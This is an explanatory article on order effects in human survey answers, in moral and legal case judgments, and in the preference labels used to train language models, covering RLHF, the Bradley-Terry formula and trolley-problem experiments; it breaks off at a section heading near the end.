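# Presentation order effects in human preference labels and in language model moral verdicts

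## What order effects are and how comparisons become training data

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused only by the order in which the material is presented. Survey researchers have known about order effects for decades. They now matter in AI development too, because developers train language models partly on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and increasingly use language models to make such judgments.

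A standard example is a Gallup poll from September 1997, described in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013). Over two days, Gallup asked 1,002 people whether they generally thought Bill Clinton, then the US president, was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore, the vice president. Half the respondents heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first, with identical wording.

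| Share answering "yes" | Asked about first | Asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gore's lead | 18 points | 3 points |

Each column of this table combines answers from different people. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, sorts the same figures by which question each group heard first. The Clinton-first half gave Clinton 50% and Gore 60%, while the Gore-first half gave Gore 68% and Clinton 57%. Gore therefore led by 10 points in one half and 11 in the other. A pollster who had used only one order would have found roughly the same lead with either, and could not have seen that both men's ratings depended on the order.

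Chance is a poor explanation for either shift. With about 500 people in each half, the standard error of the difference between the halves is roughly 3 percentage points, so Clinton's rise of 7 points is a little over two standard errors and Gore's fall of 8 points is more than two and a half. But these are only net shifts, because no respondent answered in both orders. A rise of 7 points could mean that 7% of people would have changed their answer to "yes", or that 20% would have changed to "yes" and 13% to "no". To find the flip rate, the share of items on which a verdict reverses when only the order changes, a researcher has to test the same judge in both orders. This is easy with a language model, which can start each trial afresh, but harder with people because they remember the question.

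Gallup routinely splits its samples this way, as Moore explains in *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?*, an article on a different poll. Such precautions include randomization, which lets chance decide the order for each judgment or each judge, and counterbalancing, which ensures that each order occurs equally often.

### Three kinds of order effect

The Clinton-Gore result is a sequence effect, an order effect in which earlier items or answers change the response to a later item. When the items are moral cases, this is called a case order effect. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, define it as deciding a pair of cases differently in the order A–B than in the order B–A, and illustrate it with two trolley cases. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill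 one. In Fat Man, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. A reader would show a case order effect if they approved of flipping the switch when that case came first but condemned it after reading Fat Man, even though the facts of Switch were the same.

Position bias is a tendency, within a single question, to choose an option because of where it appears (first or second, left or right). For example, someone might say that breaking a promise to a dying friend is worse than lying to a court when the question lists the broken promise first, but say that the lie is worse when the question lists the lie first.

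An argument order effect is a change in the verdict on one case that comes from the order of the reasons or evidence for and against. For example, a school counsellor has told the police what a pupil confided to her. One version of the story gives the reason for telling them (the pupil had threatened a classmate) before the reason against (the counsellor had promised secrecy), and a second version reverses the two. Both versions present the same case and ask the same question, with no list of options. If a reader calls the counsellor wrong after the first version and right after the second, the order of the reasons changed the verdict.

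Researchers sometimes call all three "order effects", so a finding about one can be mistaken for support for another. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, warn against this mistake in the literature on language models. They point out that position bias in a multiple-choice test arises at the response stage, whereas the order of evidence affects how a judge combines information over time.

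A judge can have a strong position bias without any sequence effect, or a strong sequence effect without any measurable position bias. Suppose one judge always picks the option on the left. Her position bias is as large as it can be, but her sequence effect is zero because the preceding item has no influence on her. Another judge rules on one case at a time and always repeats his previous verdict. He has a very large sequence effect, but his position bias can't be measured because he never chooses from a list of options. Swapping left and right would detect the first judge's position bias but not the second judge's sequence effect.

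Position bias and sequence effects also differ in what the judge knows when answering. A person who chooses between two options, or rules on a case after hearing both sides, has seen all the material, and only its arrangement varies. In a sequence, the judge answers the earlier cases before seeing the later ones. Respondents whom Gallup asked about Clinton first did not know that a question about Gore was coming, while those asked about Clinton second had just been thinking about Gore. A sequence effect is therefore harder to call a plain error than position bias is, because an earlier case might remind a careful judge of something that matters to the later one. Even then, the two orders yield different verdicts on identical facts, and at most one of those verdicts can be the judge's considered view.

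Different kinds of order effect can also mix in one experiment. A reader might be asked to choose the better of two long answers to a moral question, one defending an act and one condemning it. Swapping the answers changes both where each one appears on the screen and which arguments the reader meets first. If the choice changes with the swap, the experiment alone cannot show whether position or argument order was responsible. A design could separate the two by presenting the arguments first, then offering two short options, and varying the order of the arguments and the order of the options independently.

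An order effect is called assimilation when a later judgment moves towards an earlier one, and contrast when it moves away. The poll shows assimilation for both men. Clinton's rating rose towards Gore's when Clinton came second, and Gore's fell towards Clinton's when Gore came second. Moore (2002) reported this result in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects* and called the pattern a consistency effect. In the trolley example, condemning the switch because one has just condemned the push is assimilation, while finding the switch mild compared with the push is contrast. If some readers assimilate and others contrast, the two effects can cancel out, leaving the average unchanged even though many individual verdicts move.

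Primacy means giving more weight to what came first, and recency means giving more weight to what came last. Both words are used for lists of options and for bodies of evidence, which is another source of confusion. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide to questionnaire design, uses them for answer lists, where people on the telephone tend to pick options they heard late and people filling in a form tend to pick options near the top. The psychology paper *Learning about causal relations that change over time* uses them for the influence of early or late information on a final judgment. The reader who sided with whichever reason about the school counsellor came last showed recency in this second sense, but we can't infer from that which end of a list she would favour.

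### From a comparison to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used training method, uses comparisons between two options as training data. Lambert (2025) describes the method in an introductory book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It has four steps and starts with a language model that can already produce fluent text and follow instructions.

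1. **Two responses.** The model writes two responses to the same prompt. A user has asked, for instance, whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. Response A advises telling her at once. Response B advises speaking to the husband first. An interface displays both.
2. **A choice.** A person, whom developers call an annotator or labeller, picks the better response. The record of that choice is a preference label.
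3. **A reward model.** From many such labels, developers train a second model to give any response a single number, its score or reward. Training pushes the scores of chosen responses up relative to the scores of the responses they beat.
4. **Training towards high scores.** The language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually add a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from where it began.

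People take part only in the second step. In the fourth step, the reward model can score vast numbers of responses that no annotator sees, so any patterns it learned from the labels, good or bad, carry over to new prompts.

Lambert stresses that "chosen" means better than the alternative on the screen, not correct, and both responses may be bad. Some interfaces ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, on a scale of perhaps eight points from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before they train the reward model. Because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, many teams have a language model make the comparisons, a practice known as AI feedback. Any order effects in that model's choices enter the data just as a person's would.

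Writing about interfaces in general, Lambert calls the design of data collection more an art than a science, because few researchers have studied how small changes affect what people do. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes labels as judgments that people make under particular instructions and time pressure, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Presentation order is another of the conditions under which people make these judgments.

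RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected responses. It still needs preference labels, and its standard form uses the same formula for turning scores into choices.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one option wins. If $r_A$ is the score of response A and $r_B$ the score of response B, then

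$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with A ahead by 3 it is about 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

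Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation by inferring scores from choices. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the score difference that makes those choices most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, about 0.99. Real datasets often have just one label per pair, so developers fit the model to many pairs at once. For each label, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is about 0.31 for a label favouring A and about 1.31 for a label favouring B. The procedure then adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. Frequent wins become large score differences, whatever the reason for the wins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the formula as an approximation and the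 score as standing for whatever the annotators were responding to.

The formula contains only the two scores, so it gives A the same chance of winning whether A appears first or second, and regardless of what the annotator saw just before. Suppose annotators choose A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The first rate requires a score difference of about 1.39 and the second a difference of about 0.41, so no single pair of scores can fit both. A researcher can add a term for position, but only if the dataset records it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual entry in a preference dataset as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Unless the people who collected the data also saved each response's position on the screen and which item the annotator had judged just before, nobody can later tell from those entries how much order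 affected the choices.

The order of arguments within a response, by contrast, is part of the text that the reward model scores. If annotators favour answers that put the case against an act last, the reward model can learn to score such answers higher.

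## Why a judgment of one moral case moves after another

Most experiments on case order effects use Switch and the case of the large man on the bridge, which psychologists usually call Footbridge or Push (Push from here on). Philippa Foot brought the runaway trolley into moral philosophy in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson added the bridge in 1976. Most people approve of diverting the trolley in Switch and disapprove of pushing the man in Push. The pair is useful for studying order because the cases are similar enough for a reader to feel that they call for the same answer, while the usual answers differ enough that one can influence the other.

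Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) ran an early test of order effects in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*. They gave people short series of dilemmas, ordered from the most acceptable action to the least or the reverse, and asked how much they agreed with acting, on a scale from −5 to +5. Order changed the answers when all the dilemmas in a series were of one kind, but had no major effect in two series that mixed kinds.

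Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reexamined those figures by comparing the ratings of each dilemma across the two orders. One series combined Switch with two medical cases, in which a doctor could save five patients only by killing a healthy person. Average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last, while ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. In the series with only trolley cases, ratings of Switch and an intermediate case changed with the order, but ratings of Push did not. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008) had found much the same pattern. In their study, 94% of participants accepted diverting the trolley when Switch came first and 78% when it followed Push, but acceptance of pushing was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

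Wiegmann and colleagues inferred a general pattern from these results. An action that people usually accept loses support when it comes straight after one they usually reject, but an action they usually reject does not gain support when it follows an acceptable one. This pattern needed a test on new data, because it was drawn from finished studies and judgments had shifted in only four of the eleven dilemmas in Petrinovich and O'Neill's three series.

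### Five trolley cases in two orders

For that test Wiegmann and colleagues wrote five cases. In each, a runaway train is heading for three railway workers, and an employee named Karl can save them only by doing something that kills a stranger. Besides Push and Switch there were three cases in between:

- **Trap:** Karl opens a trapdoor under a person on the bridge, who falls and stops the train.
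- **Redirect:** Karl diverts a second train, with a person inside, into the path of the runaway.
- **Run Over:** Karl diverts an empty train into its path, and that train runs over a person on the connecting track.

Participants rated whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). To learn how people judge each case on its own, the researchers first showed 100 students at the University of Göttingen one case each. They then had 50 participants judge all five cases on a computer that did not let them change earlier ratings. Half went from Switch to Push, and the rest went in the reverse order.

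| Mean rating | Judged alone | Series starting with Switch | Series starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

Starting with Switch left every rating within about 0.6 points of the rating people gave that case alone. Starting with Push lowered the ratings of the other four cases by 1.3 to 1.9 points. Push scored 2.16 in both orders, although the scale left room for it to rise by almost four points. For Switch, the change reversed the majority. When people judged that case first, 17 of 25 approved of diverting the train, and when they judged it last, 17 of 25 disapproved.

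Individual answers followed the same pattern. People were much more likely to repeat a "no" than a "yes" in the second case. Of the 20 people who first rejected the push, only 3 went on to approve of Switch, while 11 of the 17 who first approved of Switch then rejected the push.

Trap did not quite fit the prediction, because its rating also fell even though its average when judged alone was slightly below the midpoint of 3.5. Wiegmann and colleagues therefore loosened their rule so that the later case no longer had to be acceptable, only less objectionable than the one before it.

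They attributed the unusually large effect to the small steps between neighbouring cases, which made it hard for participants to find a place to stop saying "no". They did not vary the similarity of the cases, so this remains a conjecture. Later experiments give it some support. When Switch came directly after Push, its rating fell by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 in this study, though the later participants were British online volunteers rather than people tested in a Göttingen laboratory.

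### Rival explanations

One explanation is that emotion from the first case carries over to the second. In a brain imaging study, Joshua Greene and colleagues found that cases like Push produced more activity in regions that process emotion than cases like Switch did. Someone who has just imagined pushing a man to his death may still be upset when reading Switch, and may therefore condemn the diversion. In the other order, Switch arouses little emotion to carry over, and Push is upsetting whatever came before it. If this is right, other upsetting material should also lower ratings of Switch, and cases that upset nobody should show no order effect.

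Another explanation is that people want to be consistent. A person who has refused to kill one to save three may feel bound to refuse again. The simplest version of this explanation predicts that each verdict will move the other, because someone who has approved of Switch should also feel some pressure to approve of Push. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman suggested in 2012 that the verdict on Push overrides the verdict on Switch, and not the other way around, because emotion makes it stronger. On this version, whichever verdict people hold more firmly should move the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that professional philosophers are no less subject to these order effects than other people.

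A related idea is that people who forbid something tend to look for a reason, and a reason such as "you must not kill an innocent person" then applies to every later case in the series. They seldom feel the need to justify permitting something, so a permissive judgment gives them no principle to apply next.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, proposed a different account, based on the causal structure of the cases. In Switch, diverting the train saves three people and separately kills one. If the train stopped just after changing tracks, the three would still live and nobody would die. The death is a side effect, so a reader can think about the act and the rescue, or about the act and the death. In Push, the death is a step toward the rescue, because the man's body stops the train. A reader can think about the push and the death without the rescue,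 but cannot trace how the push leads to the rescue without including the death.

This account explains the asymmetry. Push draws attention to the path from the act to a death. Switch also contains such a path, so people who read Push first notice it, see the diversion more as a killing, and rate the diversion lower. Reading Switch first draws attention to a path from the act to a rescue that bypasses the death. Push has no such path, so reading Switch first does not change how people rate Push. One case can shift another only if the later case contains the path that the earlier one highlights and people rate the two clearly differently when they judge each alone. When both conditions hold, the later rating should move towards the earlier one, which is assimilation.

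To test this, Wiegmann and Waldmann invented a case called PosPush. A train will hit three people, whose bodies would stop it before it reached a fourth person further down the line. A bystander can push the three to safety, but then the train will run on and kill the fourth. As in Push, the bystander pushes people, but here the push causes the death only by way of the rescue. Judging Push first should therefore have no effect on judgments of PosPush, even though the two cases receive very different ratings.

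| Case rated | Paired with | Mean when first | Mean when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| PosPush | Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Push | PosPush | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Switch | PosPush | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| PosPush | Switch | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Switch, 1,000 saved | Push, 1,000 saved | 4.94 | 3.66 |
| Push, 1,000 saved | Switch, 1,000 saved | 3.08 | 3.37 |

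Ratings of PosPush did not fall after Push. This is a problem for the emotion account, because the distress Push causes should have lowered them too. A defender could reply that distress spreads only to neutral cases, not to ones that readers feel good about, but Wiegmann and Waldmann point out that nobody would have predicted this beforehand.

In the pairs with 1,000 people at stake, the rating of Switch fell by 1.28 points and the rating of Push did not change significantly. This is evidence against the idea that Switch moves only because people are less sure about it. Raising the number saved brought Push close to the middle of the scale and Switch closer to the top, so if people changed whichever judgment they were less sure about, Push should have shifted instead.

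The evidence that Switch can also move upwards is much weaker. It rose by 0.41 points after PosPush, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 times in 100.

A further experiment used stories about a burning house, a shark and poisonous fumes, each in a version built like Switch and a version built like Push. Ratings of the Switch-like versions fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when they came second, while ratings of the Push-like versions barely changed (2.60 and 2.69). The pattern was similar whether the two cases came from the same story or from different ones. Another experiment asked people to rate the act from 1 ("a clear case of killing") to 6 (a clear case of saving). Switch scored 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 after Push, so reading Push changed how people described the act as well as whether they approved of it.

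### Which features of Push matter

Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, varied what participants read before Switch. In the first of five experiments, some participants read an upsetting text with no trolley in it, either a story about incest between siblings or a newspaper report about parents whose baby was left alone while they played an online game. Neither text affected ratings of Switch, while reading Push first lowered them from 4.02 to 3.28. This counts against the emotion account, although Wiegmann and Okan assumed that the texts upset people without measuring this, and disgust at incest may not be the feeling Push arouses.

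Two experiments tested whether people carry a principle forward from Switch. In one, 36 students had to justify their verdict on Switch before continuing through the series to Push. In the other, some students first judged a case in which a worker has time to save either one person or three, which was meant to bring "save the greater number" to mind. Neither changed the later ratings. This could mean either that people do not carry principles from case to case or that "save the greater number" is too weak to override their feelings about the later cases.

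The fourth experiment varied how many people the push would save. Switch scored 4.40 when judged alone and clearly lower after the ordinary Push, which saves three people. It fell less after a version that saved 100, as one would expect given that participants found that push fairly acceptable (3.61). After a version that saved nobody, Switch scored 4.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from its score alone.

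Most of the explanations don't easily account for that last result. Killing a man for nothing should be at least as upsetting as killing him to save three, and it breaks the rule "do not kill" just as plainly. The causal model account has trouble too, because both of its conditions for transfer seem to hold. A pointless push leads from an act to a death, as one path in Switch does, and the two cases get very different ratings. A defender could say that the account covers only dilemmas, and that a killing with no benefit to weigh against it isn't one. Wiegmann and Okan concluded that a case must involve a trade-off of lives to influence judgments of Switch, which describes the finding without explaining it.

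In the final experiment, a case about a surgeon who takes a healthy person's organs to save three patients also lowered approval of Switch, though less than Push did. Approval fell just as much among participants who read the earlier case without giving a verdict on it. They may have formed an opinion of that case, but they had not stated one, so a wish to appear consistent cannot be the whole explanation.

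### Teacups instead of people

In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) tested whether emotion or causal structure explains the order effect by reducing the emotion and keeping the structure. They first repeated the basic experiment with 162 people. Support for Switch was again lower after Push, by 0.6 standard deviations, while support for Push did not change with order. They then replaced the push with a remotely operated trapdoor. The gap between the two cases was wider when Switch came first, but neither case shifted significantly, so this is weak evidence of an order effect without physical force.

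The sharper test used two cases about teacups. In one, a toy train is about to break five cups, and a person can divert it to a side track where it will break one. In the other, a toy truck is about to break the cups, and the only way to stop it is to throw a cup at it. Diverting the train has the same causal structure as Switch, and throwing the cup has the same causal structure as Push, but losing a cup upsets hardly anyone. The emotion account therefore predicts no order effect, while the causal model account predicts the usual one-sided effect.

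Neither prediction held up. When 333 people judged whether the person had violated a household rule against breaking teacups, they saw throwing as a clearer violation than diverting, but the order of the cases made no difference. When another 311 people judged whether the person should sacrifice the cup, support for diverting was 0.45 standard deviations lower if they had judged throwing first, and support for throwing was 0.27 standard deviations higher if they had judged diverting first.

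The wording of the question does not seem to explain why order had no effect on judgments of Push. In a final experiment with human victims, 310 people judged either whether the agent should act or whether the agent had broken the rule "not to kill". Under both questions, order shifted judgments of Switch but not of Push, though the shift in Switch was only marginally significant for the rule question.

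The emotion account can explain why order didn't affect the rule judgments about teacups, but not why order affected what people thought the person should do. The causal model account fits the results less well, because it implies that ratings of a case built like Push cannot rise after one built like Switch, and ratings of throwing a teacup did rise. Mihailov and colleagues still read their results as support for the account overall. They suggest that causal paths matter less when the thing sacrificed has no moral status of its own, which reconciles the account with the results by limiting it to persons. If people simply want to be consistent, judgments should move in both directions. The version that adds strength of conviction might predict the same, since few people feel strongly about either way of breaking a cup. But the two-way shift comes from a single experiment, and Mihailov and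 colleagues call for a replication.

### Case order in legal decisions

Troop and Lagnado applied the method to law, with 1,023 participants across five studies, nearly all of them lay people. Only the first three studies had people decide one case after another. The last two tested an explanation.

In Study 1, 199 people acted as judges and decided whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life there so that his organs could save two other people. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. Study 2 had 210 people act as jurors in two cases based on *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English case in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy. In the "apprentice" case, two senior sailors secretly agree to kill the youngest. In the "captain" case, all three draw lots and the captain loses. Participants gave a verdict and rated the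 request (Study 1) or the defence (Study 2) from 0 to 100.

| Case | Mean rating, first → second | Verdict, first → second |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 57.9 → 43.4 | 62% → 39% grant the request |
| Depression | 32.8 → 27.2 | 21% → 9% grant the request |
| Apprentice | 51.5 → 36.2 | 71% → 82% guilty |
| Captain | 69.3 → 64.4 | 37% → 48% guilty |

The Study 1 results resemble the trolley results. Support for the more acceptable request fell after participants judged the less acceptable one, turning a majority for granting it into a majority against. In Study 2, judgments of the less acceptable case shifted away from those of the milder case before it. None of the trolley accounts predicts this contrast effect. It appeared again in Study 3, where 71% of participants convicted the sailors in the apprentice case when they judged it alone and 92% did so after the captain case.

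Troop and Lagnado describe the order effects as invariably asymmetrical. The ratings in Studies 1 and 2 support this, since ratings of one case in each pair fell by about 15 points and ratings of the other fell by about 5, which was not significant. The verdicts support it less clearly. Approvals of the depression request also fell significantly, and in Study 2 guilty verdicts rose by 10 or 11 percentage points in both cases. Study 3 could not test the asymmetry because nobody judged the captain case second.

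All four cases in the table were judged less favorably when they came second, whatever came before them. A simpler explanation may therefore be that people became stricter with the second case. The "assimilation" of Study 1 and the "contrast" of Study 2 would then be partly the same effect. An unrelated first case would have shown whether this was so, as the incest story and the newspaper report did for Switch, but none of the legal studies included one.

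Another possible explanation is that the captain case made people notice that the sailors could have drawn lots. Wiegmann and Waldmann had objected to explanations based on salience because researchers can always find some salient feature once they know the result. Troop and Lagnado named the feature and tested it. In Study 3, 75% of participants convicted after a prosecutor told them about drawing lots, hardly more than the 71% who convicted without hearing this. In Study 4, 72% of students convicted in the apprentice case, whether they discussed it in small groups or judged it alone. Study 5 used a more vivid speech about the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving survivors drew lots in 1820 or soon after. When asked afterwards what the sailors could have done differently, 37% of those who had read the speech mentioned a fairer way of choosing, compared with 9% of the others, but the conviction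 rates were 68% and 63%, a difference well within chance.

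## Philosophers judging trolley cases in two orders

Nearly all the people in these experiments were new to the cases, whereas many professional philosophers have taught the trolley problem for years. Philosophers also use verdicts on such cases as evidence for or against general moral principles. If training made philosophers' verdicts stable, order effects in students and online volunteers would be no reason to distrust those verdicts.

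Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared people with graduate degrees in philosophy, people with graduate degrees in other subjects, and people with no graduate degree. Everyone judged pairs of cases in one order or the other. Some pairs resembled Switch and Push. Others paired an act with an omission (snatching a life vest from a drowning person, or failing to offer him one). In others, the conduct was the same but the luck differed (a drunk driver hits a tree, or hits a girl).

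One measure in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) was how often people gave both cases in a pair the same rating. For the trolley pairs, 54% of philosophers did so when the Switch-like case came first and 73% when the Push-like case came first. Among philosophers with a PhD in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. The comparison groups showed order effects of about the same size.

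Participants also said whether they accepted some general principles, including the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine is a standard reason for treating Push and Switch differently. Of the philosophers who had seen the Switch-like case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the Push-like case first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman took this to mean that order had shifted the philosophers' verdicts, and that the philosophers had then chosen a principle to fit those verdicts.

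### A second attempt, with time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance of resisting the effect. They emailed members of philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States, leaving out those they had contacted before. The respondents included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors who specialized in ethics.

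Each respondent judged Switch and one other case, in random order. Half judged Push, in which the victim was a hiker with a heavy backpack and a runaway boxcar replaced the trolley. The rest judged Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path, so nobody touches the victim. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

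Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the respondents to reflect on arguments on both sides, variants of the case, and other ways of describing it. These respondents also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before the question appeared. Their median times were 98 seconds for the first case and 66 for the second, about twice the other respondents' 49 and 34.

| Case | Mean rating when first | Mean rating when second | Difference in standard deviations (d) |
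|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Ratings of Switch shifted by a full point between the two orders, from the good side of neutral to just on the bad side. Push and Drop became slightly more acceptable after Switch, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. Most earlier experiments found no shift in Push, but they were much smaller. This one had about 700 people rating Push, enough to detect a shift of 0.3 points. The order effect therefore seems to be much larger for Switch than for Push and Drop, rather than confined to Switch as the causal model account predicts.

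Because each case moved towards the other, more people gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came second.

| Pair and group | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all respondents | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all respondents | 46% | 70% |
| Both pairs, professors specializing in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Both pairs, all other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

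Instructions to reflect made people more likely to distinguish the cases but did not measurably reduce the effect of order. Of those who received the instructions, 39% gave the cases equal ratings, compared with 54% of those who did not. Among the philosophers, 77% were familiar with trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the experiment, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than the remaining philosophers. The ethics professors showed a larger one, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman urge caution because they made many such comparisons and the difference fell just short of significance.

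The comparison between philosophers and other respondents is less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the last two rows of the table combined, the share of philosophers giving equal ratings rose by about 14 percentage points when Switch came second. The rise among other respondents, calculated from the totals, was about 27 points. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the study was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. For the ratings themselves, however, the study had at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference in the order effect between the groups, and it found none for any of the three cases. Philosophical training may therefore give partial protection against treating the cases as equivalent, but it does not remove the order effect.

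The same people also judged disaster scenarios, choosing between a programme that would certainly save some victims and one that might save all or none. The outcomes were worded in terms of how many people would be "saved" or how many would "die". The wording people saw first shifted their second choice towards the usual answer for that first wording, and the effect was no weaker for philosophers.

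The effect on principles did not replicate. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes a gap as large as the 16 points found in 2012. Unlike in 2012, however, half the respondents were told to reflect, half saw Drop instead of Push, and the disaster scenarios came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers who did not know of the earlier research answered under conditions close to those of 2012. They showed no difference either (22 of 40 against 14 of 26), but the group is too small to rule one out.

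Philosophers' principles depended partly on the cases they had just read. Of those who saw Drop, 32% said that harming one person face to face to help several was morally better than doing so less personally, compared with 22% of those who saw Push. This difference comes from which cases they read, not the order in which they read them.

### The argument from order effects to unreliability

Some philosophers have concluded from results like these that verdicts on cases are poor evidence. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong published a well-known version of the argument in 2008, which Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out premise by premise before criticizing it. His version also covers effects of wording. Restricted to order, it goes roughly as follows:

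1. The order in which someone reads two cases has no bearing on whether the act in either case is right.
2. People's verdicts on some cases change with the order.
3. Verdicts that change with something irrelevant are unreliable.
4. Therefore, people are not justified in holding these verdicts unless they have independent support for them.

Sinnott-Armstrong argues against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified even if the person cannot infer them from anything else. If he is right, a philosopher who cites the verdict that diverting the trolley is permissible as evidence for a principle also needs an argument for that verdict. The verdict could still be true, and someone with a good argument for it could be justified in believing it.

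This argument needs fewer moral assumptions than most attacks on moral judgment. A critic who calls a way of judging unreliable normally has to rely on other moral judgments, and somebody can then ask why those are reliable. Yeo calls this the regress challenge in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*. An order effect reveals mistakes even if nobody knows the right answers. If a person would call the diversion wrong in one order and permissible in the other, one verdict must be mistaken. The critic has to assume only that the order of reading doesn't change whether the diversion is permissible.

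### Learning from the first case

Few people would deny that assumption as stated, but an earlier case might still be evidence about a later one. Suppose a woman new to the trolley problem approves of diverting the trolley in Switch because five lives are more than one. If she had read Push first, she would have discovered that she does not accept every sacrifice that saves more people, and she might have thought harder about the person on the side track. Her verdict on Switch would then have been different and better informed.

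Horne and Livengood (2017) base an objection on this possibility in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*. In most of the experiments, people give a verdict after each case, so they know one case when they give their first verdict and two when they give their second. Horne and Livengood call the resulting shifts "updating effects" and reserve "genuine ordering effects" for shifts in judgments that people make after seeing everything. They argue that an updating effect is not by itself a reason to think a judgment unreliable, because the earlier case may be relevant to the later one.

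The order of the cases affected the judgments of philosophers who knew the trolley problem as much as those of philosophers who did not. If learning explained the results, the effect should have been smaller among people who already knew both cases, because rereading them would have taught them nothing new.

A defender can still argue that Push reminds philosophers of a consideration they already knew about. This is plausible, and it would make verdicts on Switch better when they come after Push. But it would also mean that philosophers who judge Switch on its own overlook something they themselves consider relevant. This supports the sceptic's conclusion about those verdicts, though not about verdicts given after Push.

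A judgment that people make only after reading all the cases is a better test. By then both groups have the same evidence, so learning should lead them to the same judgment. Philosophers answered the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading all the cases, and in 2012 their answers seemed to show a genuine ordering effect in experts. That effect failed to replicate, so most of what remains is the kind of shift that Horne and Livengood regard as potentially innocent.

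The measure of equal ratings has the same weakness. A respondent who rated Switch 3 and then Push 5 might have wanted to raise Switch to 4 or 5 after seeing both. If many respondents would have done so, the gap between 24% and 45% would shrink. An experiment could check this by letting people revise both ratings at the end. The computer in the Göttingen experiment with five trolley cases prevented such revisions.

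Horne and Livengood also argue that the sceptic's principle is too broad. Perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning are all sensitive to order in some way, so if that sensitivity were enough to discredit a judgment, hardly any judgments would be credible.

The sceptic can answer that it matters how large the effect is and whether anyone can correct it. People who compare how long two sounds last make errors that depend on which they heard first, but researchers can use a clock to measure the errors and learn when to expect them. Nobody has such an instrument for checking whether Switch deserves a 3 or a 4. This answer saves the argument from absurdity, but the sceptic now has to show that order effects on moral verdicts are large.

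### How many verdicts change

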